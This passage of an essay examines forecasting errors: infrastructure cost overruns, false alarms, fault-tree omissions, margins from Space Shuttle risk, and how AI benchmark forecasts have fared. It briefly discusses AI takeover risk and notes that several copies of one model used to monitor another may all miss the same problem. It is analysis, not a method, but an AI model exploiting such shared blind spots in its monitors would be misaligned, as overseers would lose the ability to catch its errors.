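| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

On average, costs were 39 percent above forecast and benefits were 10 percent below. The last column covers only the 327 projects that had both cost and benefit figures. Of these, 22 percent fit Hirschman's pattern. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45 percent more than planned but brought 90 percent more benefit. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein call the other 78 percent cases of a "malevolent" hiding hand.

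That name is harsher than the definition, which would include a project that met both forecasts exactly. Let *B* and *C* be a project's actual benefits and costs, and *b* and *c* the forecasts. The benefit ratio is higher than the cost ratio when *B*/*b* > *C*/*c*, or equivalently when *B*/*C* > *b*/*c*. So the test measures whether each project delivered more benefit per pound spent than its planners promised. This is the right way to find the direction of a surprise, but it doesn't determine whether the project was worth building. Using the averages in the table, a project that promised £3 of benefit for every £1 spent would deliver about £1.94, which is disappointing but still worthwhile, while one that promised £1.40 would deliver about 91p, less than it cost.

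The planners also seem to have learned little. Cost overruns showed no significant trend over time, and benefit shortfalls grew by about half a percent a year. Forecasts for US regulation have a better record. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that studies, though small, find no systematic bias in forecasts of costs and benefits, and that companies sometimes find unexpectedly cheap ways to comply. They credit this partly to competent analysts well insulated from politics. The direction of the errors may therefore depend a good deal on what the forecaster stands to gain.

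Flyvbjerg published a similar test on his own in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, and three critics replied. Lepenies (2018) objected to judging qualitative scholarship by large-sample statistics. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, wanted the test to include a project's wider effects on development. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, also called the test too narrow, and found that the hiding hand prevailed in a sample of 161 World Bank projects.

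Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, answered that Ika's data came from project supervisors, who rated projects from memory on a seven-point scale. Four of the seven points counted as success, so a supervisor answering at random would report success 57 percent of the time. He also cited a review of transport projects which found that wider effects, where they exist at all, typically add 10 to 20 percent to benefits. Even an extra 20 percent would raise the average benefit only from 0.90 to 1.08 times the forecast, well below the cost ratio of 1.39. He accepted that the hiding hand occurs in about a fifth of projects. The paper mill is a poor example of it, since Flyvbjerg quotes Ika as calling the mill a disastrous failure in the end.

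*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) estimated the benefits of 43 projects over their whole lives instead of relying on first-year benefits. Fourteen went well over budget but still produced more than they cost, and nine went over budget and made a loss. Another 18 stayed close to budget and produced more than they cost, so about three-quarters of the projects were worth building.

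Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins count all 14 projects as examples of the hiding hand. By their own figures, only seven of them saw benefits exceed the forecast by more than costs did. The other seven were still good investments, but they turned out worse than forecast. Much of the dispute comes from judging projects against two different baselines, what the planners promised and what would have happened without the project.

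The evidence suggests that large projects usually turn out worse than forecast, though many are still worth having. But those forecasts came from people who wanted to build the projects. An AI company's promises are similar, so it makes sense to discount them. The data can't show whether people who predict disaster are too pessimistic.

### The record of past technologies

Optimists often point out that people have feared new technologies before, and that most of the harms they feared were minor or never happened. World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, largely because of better medicine, food and sanitation.

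This record is strong evidence that technology has been good on average, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose that 100 major inventions each had the same chance of ending humanity. If that chance was 3 percent, people would survive all 100 about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the record rules out only risks above roughly 3 percent per invention. If the chance was 0.1 percent, they would survive about 90 percent of the time, and nobody could tell that risk from zero by looking at the record.

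Even these limits may be too generous, because nobody would be left to record an invention that killed everyone. Anyone looking back will find that humanity survived every past invention, whether the risks were large or tiny. Similarly, a survey of people who have played Russian roulette would find no deaths, because only survivors can answer it.

People disagree about how much to discount the record for this reason. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have observed any other result, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that its inventions were not very dangerous.

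Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the 100 inventions each carried a 1 percent risk or that they each carried a 0.01 percent risk. The chance of surviving them all is 37 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. Her credence in the smaller risk rises from 50 to 73 percent if she counts survival as evidence, and stays at 50 percent if she doesn't.

Smaller disasters don't raise this problem, because people survive to study them. Insurers and engineers have learned a great deal from car and plane crashes and nuclear accidents. Small AI accidents would help in the same way only if their lessons still applied to a system able to take over, and Yudkowsky's critics and defenders disagree about whether they would.

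Most of the dangers people have overcome, such as drought, wild animals and bacteria, could not plan. If people overcame them through intelligence, a more intelligent system with different aims is a reason for concern. An optimist can answer that people also needed science, infrastructure and wealth, which took centuries to build, and that an AI system would start without its own. But it could learn from our science and perhaps gain control of some of our infrastructure and wealth.

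### How many alarms were false

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), examined 88 alleged cases of regulators acting on a danger that wasn't there and upheld only four. Such cases should be easy to find if fears about technology are usually exaggerated. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain or disputed. In the other rejected cases, regulators had taken no action, the critics had overlooked some other harm, or the remedy carried risks of its own.

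One of the four was the US response to swine flu in 1976. The virus infected twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base, killing one, and resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic. The government committed $135 million to vaccinating everyone and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The programme caused some deaths. The other three were a warning label on saccharin, delays in allowing food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned.

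Hansen and Tickner found their 88 cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts, and most came from a few critics' books and articles. Four in 88 therefore doesn't measure how often warnings prove false. Since critics presumably chose their best examples, it is striking that so few held up.

But the definition was also strict. It came from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A false alarm counted only if regulators had acted on it and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not count, because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. Yet large studies found no link, so it was plainly a false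 alarm if the question is whether feared harms come true. If every undecided case also proved to be a false alarm, the total would be about 33 of the 88, or 38 percent.

A real risk can also turn out milder than people feared. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it harmed some sensitive forests, particularly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. But the 1996 federal assessment they rely on found no known damage to most forests. This was a good surprise for anyone who had expected forests to die across the country.

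Some researchers conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that people ignored. Their counts can't establish this, because nobody drew either group from a full list of warnings. The first volume of *Late Lessons* covered only ignored dangers, though its editors invited industry to submit false alarms and received no suitable ones.

An alarm can also look false because people acted on it. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. A ban might have led to more botulism, so in 1978 US regulators lowered the level of nitrite in bacon and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the compounds. Critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. But it is an example of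 people solving a problem once they notice it, as optimists expect, though the solution came only after scientists raised the alarm and regulators listened.

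## How forecasters allow for outcomes they have not thought of

The roulette player who had never heard of 00 needed to reserve a probability of about 2.6 percent for outcomes he had not listed, but he could not have worked out that figure from anything he knew. People who forecast accidents or new technologies have the same problem. They can guess how much their list leaves out, allow for mistakes in their own argument, add a margin based on how earlier projects turned out, or ask people to imagine what is missing. These methods help forecasters decide how much to allow for unlisted outcomes. When the methods also seem to show whether those outcomes will be good or bad, the direction often comes from an earlier choice, such as listing only the things that could go wrong.

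### How much "anything else" deserves

Engineers estimate the chance of a failure with a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. Its tree for a car that won't start had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

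The same researchers describe the procedure in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays each branch had caused. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches missing. The researchers warned all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. A student who allowed properly for the missing branches would have added those branches' share of the delays to "other". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

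| Group | Missing branches | Share "other" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | | 7.8% |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 13 mechanics | None | | 6.0% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The 29 students should have moved 39 of the 100 delays into "other" but moved about 6. They assigned most of the rest to the causes they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 percent to 43, although the students had learned nothing new about batteries. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. Their figures suggest the mechanics did better than that, moving about 16 delays out of 38, but the groups were small. Even the mechanics gave "other" only half of what they should have,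 and the students gave it about a third.

One simple explanation is that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind. But the students may have trusted the diagram to include the main causes, which would have made a low estimate for "other" sensible. Or they may have sorted causes differently from the researchers. A corroded cable could count as a battery problem or a starting problem, so when the diagram omits one branch, people can put some of its causes under another. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested all three explanations, partly by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. Ease of recall and ambiguous categories both contributed to the error, but trust in the diagram did not.

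The car experiment included no comparison with records of real breakdowns, so the "right" share for "other" is only what people said when they saw the full tree. A long list can mislead too, because people tend to give a category more total probability when it is divided more finely. If a forecaster gives every route to an AI catastrophe at least a 1 percent chance, and she is shown 100 independent routes, her total will be at least 63 percent, however far-fetched the routes are.

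In a follow-up study, people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. So a short list of dangers makes the overall danger look smaller, and someone who relies on it should expect bad surprises. The direction of the surprises depends on what is listed. By the same reasoning, a short list of ways to solve a problem would make a solution look less likely than it is.

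Most AI forecasts list both harms and benefits. Suppose the harms a forecaster lists add up to 20 serious accidents a year, and the benefits to 10 prevented. If each list covers half of the true total, AI causes 40 accidents and prevents 20, so the net harm is twice what she expected. If the list of benefits covers only a fifth, AI causes 40 and prevents 50, so it prevents more accidents than it causes. The experiment gives her a good reason to enlarge both catch-alls, but to know which way her forecast will be wrong, she also has to know which list is less complete. Cowen thinks it is the list of benefits, but the car study did not test this.

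### When the argument itself might be wrong

A forecaster can also fail to imagine a mistake in her own reasoning. If a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

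*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

This is the equation behind conservation of expected evidence, with "the argument is sound" in place of a piece of news. Suppose the argument has a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which brings the total risk to about two in a million. In Ord and colleagues' example, the reported risk is one in a billion. The same allowance for a flaw raises it to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, so if the disaster happened, the likely reason would be a mistake in the report.

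Doubt can also lower an estimate. If an argument that is 70 percent reliable gives a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, and the chance would otherwise be 10 percent, then the total is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 70 percent. A rearrangement of the formula covers both cases:

*P*(*X*) − *P*(*X* | *A*) = *P*(not *A*) × [*P*(*X* | not *A*) − *P*(*X* | *A*)].

The left side is how far doubt about the argument moves the forecaster's estimate. It is positive if she would put the risk higher without the argument and negative if she would put it lower. Doubt therefore moves her estimate towards her fallback, the credence she would have if the argument failed.

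| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 19% |
| 95% | 30% | 10% | 69.5% |

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimated probability of the disaster. They agree that it could in general, but they are discussing extremely low estimates, such as one in a billion, and almost any fallback estimate would be higher. They say that doubt should lower extremely high estimates.

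Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published odds for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. If there is even a one in a million chance that the physics is wrong, and then a one in a million chance of disaster, the risk is 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher. In the journal version of their article, Ord and colleagues (2010) conclude that the collider is riskier than the official estimates suggest. (A risk can be far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ and still be very small.)

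To use the formula, a forecaster needs some idea of how often good-looking arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if readers examined all of them as closely as those in the top journals. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers don't deserve retraction. They also suggest splitting the argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If *T*, *M* and *C* mean that these three are good enough for the purpose, then

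*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*)*P*(*M* | *T*)*P*(*C*).

An argument is only about 85 percent reliable if its theory is 99 percent likely to be adequate, its model is 90 percent likely to be adequate if the theory is, and its calculations are 95 percent likely to be right. Even the calculations can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation. At that rate, a report with 100 such calculations has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one mistake.

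People's confidence is a poor substitute for these figures. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of at least a million to one, they were right 90 percent of the time. In two later experiments, one of which began with a lecture on odds, participants who gave such odds were right 96 and 94 percent of the time.

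A second argument for the same conclusion reduces doubt about it. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, there is only a 1 percent chance that both are flawed. But arguments about AI are often less independent than they look. For instance, several arguments that AI could take over assume that advanced systems will pursue goals over long periods, so they may all fail if that assumption is wrong.

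Published estimates of AI risk are also much higher than estimates for colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities "very far from tiny". So although doubt nearly always raises an estimate of collider risk, it can raise or lower an estimate of AI risk. Thorstad's figure of one in five million should go up if he allows for mistakes, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty should go down. Pope's 5 percent could move either way, depending on what he would believe if his arguments about neural networks failed.

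The fallback also gives people an easy way to get the answer they want. A critic of Thorstad might say that there is surely a 1 percent chance that his argument is wrong, and surely a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. This makes the risk 0.1 percent, 5,000 times his estimate, though the critic has said nothing about AI. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects to arguments of this kind, which it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". It holds that a strong and initially implausible claim needs extensive argument, and that giving it a modest-sounding probability is not a substitute. That seems right, but a forecaster who leaves out the second half of the formula treats her argument as infallible, so she has to include a fallback and defend it as carefully as her main estimate.

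### Margins from earlier projects

Engineers routinely add a margin to their estimates of cost and weight. As Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett explain in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, the space and nuclear industries have traditionally required no such margin for the chance of an accident. These industries estimate that chance by *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts list the ways an accident could happen, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. The total leaves out anything missing from the list, and it is too low if the analysts have underestimated a danger they did list.

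The Space Shuttle shows how large the gap can be. Over the years, analysts made very different estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight:

| When analysts made the estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|
| 1982, from engineering judgment | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, using more accident data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010, after the *Columbia* accident | Between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90 |

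The Shuttle lost its crew on two of its 135 flights, about one in 68. Analysts later used the full model, which included everything learned from both accidents, to estimate the risk of each past flight. They put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model to see what a careful assessment would have found at the time. Just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* broke up, the real risk was about five times what that assessment would have estimated. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times the estimate.

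Both Shuttle accidents came from dangers that engineers already knew about. The rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, which destroyed *Challenger*, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, which destroyed *Columbia*. Engineers had underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well. So a margin based on the Shuttle mostly measures how much people underestimate the dangers they know about, and a system with more new technology might need a larger margin.

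One change to the Shuttle did have a consequence nobody expected. NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive on workplace safety. More debris then struck the orbiter, which raised total risk by about 80 percent, according to the later model.

Other rockets have a similar history. Benjamin and colleagues looked at 19 launch systems from around the world and found that about 28 percent of their first few launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7 percent of all their launches. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk assessments miss this higher early failure rate because they usually describe a mature rocket, after engineers have fixed many of the faults exposed by tests and early flights. According to slides from NASA's Glenn Research Center, reliability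 estimates also concentrate on hardware, although most root causes of launch failures are human.

If a risk assessment describes the mature rocket, its figure should be multiplied by about four for the first few flights, so a calculated risk of 1 in 200 becomes 1 in 50. Multiplying the probability does not work for larger risks, since four times 30 percent is 120 percent. A forecaster can multiply the odds instead. A 30 percent risk has odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying them by four gives 12 to 7, or a risk of about 63 percent.

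Forecasters also underestimate risk when parts that look independent share a weakness. Suppose a nuclear reactor has five emergency cooling systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion. But Slovic and colleagues report that at Browns Ferry in Alabama, the control cables for all five ran close together, and a single fire damaged every system. An AI company that uses several copies of one model to watch another could underestimate risk in the same way, because the copies may all miss the same problem.

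Unlike the formula for flawed arguments, an engineering margin takes its direction from evidence, since new rockets fail more often than their designers calculate. But the right direction still depends on how people made the forecast. NASA planned for its Mars rover *Opportunity* to work for 90 days, and it worked for more than 14 years. The engineers had designed it to last 90 days even if a good deal went wrong, so the estimate was cautious and they should have expected the rover to last longer. Multiplying its chance of failure by four would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

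Forecasters may also choose the margin with hindsight. People study the Shuttle partly because it had two famous accidents, and a programme with no accidents would suggest a smaller correction, so the 19 launch systems are better evidence. The choice is harder for a forecaster of AI, who has no record of earlier systems that could have taken over and must use a margin from another field. A margin from rockets, like the cost overruns on dams and railways, is a reason to discount developers' claims about their own systems, but not to raise Yudkowsky's estimate.

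### Imagining disasters on purpose

In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers what they would have to pay if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. No such attack had ever happened, but the programme specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered downwind.

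In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing the same for advanced AI. They sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but which haven't happened, and those that have happened. Waiting would eventually reveal every danger, but only by letting each one happen, so they want people to imagine as many as possible beforehand.

In one procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and sends it to a group of underwriters, people with experience of pricing insurance. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do, and revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the answers into an estimate of the total risk, publishes it with the story, and then writes another story. The writers and underwriters should work independently, and the stories should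 explain what causes what, including which actions would have prevented the disaster.

They describe the effects of a technology over time with the equation

*X*(*t*) = α*t* + σ*w*(*t*) − (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ).

Here α is the steady trend, σ*w*(*t*) is ordinary random variation, which can be good or bad, and each *Z* is the loss from a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen λ times a year on average and each causes a loss of ξ, the expected change per year is α − λξ.

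Suppose an AI industry brings steady gains of £10 billion a year, and underwriters put the yearly chance of a £300 billion catastrophe at 2 percent. The expected gain is 10 − 0.02 × 300, or £4 billion a year. If writers then imagine another kind of catastrophe, equally likely and equally costly, the expected gain becomes an expected loss of £2 billion a year (10 − 2 × 0.02 × 300). An analyst who counted only catastrophes that had already happened would still expect a gain of £10 billion a year.

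Every sudden jump in this model is a loss, which is reasonable for insurers because they need to know what they might have to pay. But a forecaster can't use the model to find out whether surprises tend to be bad, because it leaves out sudden gains. To include them, she would add breakthroughs that happen μ times a year and are worth η each, which makes the expected change α − λξ + μη. A 3 percent yearly chance of an unforeseen cure worth £200 billion would add £6 billion to the expected change and restore the original result.

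Good values for μ and η would be harder to get than for λ and ξ. Insurers record losses because they pay for them, but they don't have the same reason to record gains, such as the discovery that a disease is curable. Health economists and investors could estimate some of the gains. Someone would also have to put cures and catastrophes on one scale, and writers would have to work as hard on stories about good outcomes as on stories about bad ones, since otherwise the longer list would just reflect the greater effort.

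A forecaster could partly check for unequal effort in looking for dangers and benefits by borrowing a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams work separately. One lists 20 dangers, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's dangers, so its 15 are probably about half of all dangers, which makes about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 are missing. If the same exercise for benefits suggested that 40 were missing, the forecaster would have some evidence that surprises will more often be good, but would still have to ask how large they were. The method assumes that the teams think independently. If they have read the same books, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of how many are missing will be too low. The teams also cannot list possibilities that no one can yet imagine.

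Detailed stories can also make an event seem more likely than it is. A bomb at one corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in the United States that year, yet the detailed version is easier to picture. Underwriters therefore have to price the whole class of similar events and treat the story as one example. In the 1970s, biologists drew public attention to the remote possibility that gene-splicing experiments would create dangerous organisms. According to an account quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Leading researchers soon regretted raising the subject.

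Carpenter and colleagues expect their procedure to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because underwriters can assign a low probability to a story that proves implausible once written out in full. The procedure is most likely to work if underwriters are willing to say when a story is implausible. If an agency published only the alarming results, its forecasts would drift toward pessimism, like those of a forecaster who keeps adding dangers to her list and never removes any.

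### What AI forecasters do now

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a catch-all in the 2025 timelines forecast that accompanied its scenario *AI 2027*. One model in the forecast estimated when AI systems would outperform the best human programmers. It started from the point at which systems would do very well on a set of test tasks. The forecasters listed the gaps that would remain between those tests and the real job, such as working with very large programs or without quick feedback, and estimated how long each would take to close. They included an entry for difficulties they hadn't identified.

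An entry like that can only delay the forecast date. Suppose the listed gaps take 24 months to close and the forecaster allows 6 months for the rest. If she underestimates the unlisted gaps as badly as the 29 students underestimated "other", the allowance should be about 20 months, and the total 44 months instead of 30. Forecasting research is very different from guessing why a car won't start, so this example shows only how sensitive the date is to the allowance. She might also have missed a shortcut, such as a training method that closes three of the gaps at once. To allow for that, she would need an entry that could subtract time. Either way, the entry concerns the date, and a late arrival isn't good or bad in itself.

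Other writers allow for outcomes they have not thought of without putting a number on them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The dangers they list include destructive "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated", and their list of challenges has a separate heading for unknown unknowns. Their list of what the last century produced gives some idea of what such a category might hold. It includes the atomic bomb and biological weapons, and also penicillin, oral contraceptives and solar power. Few forecasters in 1925 would have named many of these, and anyone who assumed that the unforeseen inventions would all be good, or all bad, would have been wrong.

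Forecasters have reason to worry even about technologies they have not thought of, because AI could speed up research far more than it speeds up people's conversations, elections or court cases. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much more dangerous. The optimists' case relies on people noticing a problem and responding to it, and people with a tenth of the time will probably respond worse, whatever the problem is.

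This is a better argument for expecting bad surprises than a long list of dangers, since it applies to dangers that aren't on the list. But it applies only to technologies that people have to manage carefully. A new antibiotic does most of its good without much deliberation, and patients gain if it arrives nine years early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect large benefits of this kind, and explicitly say they aren't arguing that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

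MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparations that would help with many different surprises. For example, developers could build AI tools that improve group decisions before the fast period begins, and governments could make sure that no single country controls all the data centres and chip factories. A government can make such preparations without estimating how likely unforeseen outcomes are or whether they would tend to be good or bad. It can't leave them all to later AI systems, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the hard decisions to arrive before people have AI systems they can trust to help.

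## What the record of AI surprises shows

Forecasters can base some of their margins on AI's own record, as well as on rockets and dams, because the dates of many AI predictions have now passed. Most of these predictions concern *benchmarks*, standard sets of test problems used to compare systems. Benchmarks produce scores, so anyone can check whether a forecast was too high or too low. Predictions about how systems will behave or affect people are rarer and harder to check, though they matter more for whether surprises are good or bad.

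### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best system in 2021 answered 6.9 percent correctly. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 68 percent. Both results were surprises in the strict sense, because they fell in the far tails of the probability distributions the forecasters had entered.

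Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too bold in predicting a MATH score above 50 percent by 2025. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

He considered whether the forecasters had just done a bad job. The contest's website, Hypermind, limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may have made some of them look more confident than they were. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, and that forecast had no such limit. The score of 50.3 percent came at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. In other words, Samotsvety gave only a one in four chance that systems would do better by 2026 than they actually did in 2022. (There was some bad luck in the timing too. The record MATH score came out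 on the very day the forecasts fell due.)

The errors went in both directions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark but somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a system can still recognise pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it. If the danger depends on capability relative to the means of controlling it, then faster progress than forecast in mathematics and slower progress in resisting manipulation is an unwelcome combination. However, one benchmark is weak evidence for such a pattern.

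Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU, but both results were well within the range he expected, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU again. Their median was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published techniques would give 74.2 percent.

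He also checked his reasoning and found that most of the ways he had listed for MATH scores to improve did contribute. He had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data, which pushed scores up, and that the next record-holder might have had less specialised mathematical training than the last one, which pushed them down. With one omission in each direction, his overall estimate came out about right.

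By conservation of expected evidence, forecasters who learn that they have been underestimating progress should raise their next forecasts, so a direction in one year's errors may be gone by the next. Among experts as a group, however, the underestimation has lasted longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and it had earlier found the same error on three other benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU.

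This example is weaker than it looks. The problems on LiveCodeBench Pro change over time, so scores on later sets may be lower, but the forecast question counts the best score on any set. A reader also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. A system that solves 15 percent of such problems would get at least five out of 15 about 6 percent of the time. A lucky score becomes more likely when many models take the test and only the best result counts, for the same reason that the best-looking of several plans tends to disappoint.

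The superforecasters also disagreed a good deal, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of them predicted a score of at least 60 percent by 2030, so GPT-5.2 was no great surprise to them.

As in the survey, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the broader claim that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which leaves safety measures behind and makes every other risk worse. But the benchmark results are less independent than they seem, because a better language model usually does better at mathematics, exams and programming all at once. A forecaster who fails to foresee one such model will therefore underestimate progress on several benchmarks.

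### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In the scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, graded its early predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared the pace of events with the pace in the scenario, so a change that took twelve months instead of the predicted six would have a pace of 50 percent. They put the overall pace for the measurable predictions at about 65 percent.

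One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 percent. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, with OpenAI earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, with 75 as a working figure. By then the group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the change from 65 to 75 percent does not necessarily mean that AI sped up. The 65 percent figure also depended on how the group combined its results. It averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it did not want that subject to count for nearly half. Averaging the 15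 predictions individually would have made the earlier figure 75 percent.

The choice of baseline made an even larger difference to how accurate another prediction looked. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the longest coding tasks that the systems can do reliably, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. The forecasters had published a graph of how this length would grow, and real progress ran at 66 percent of the pace it showed. But the graph was wrong. The forecasters had meant to plot a central path from the forecasting model, and progress ran at 104 percent of that path's pace.

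A scenario can also differ from its authors' best guess. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the median date for an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers. Lifland thought the model might have flaws nobody had noticed, so he chose 2030 instead. He now says he is glad he did, and he plans a smaller adjustment for the group's newer model because more people have tested it. Allowing for unknown unknowns has been a success so far, but neither date has arrived.

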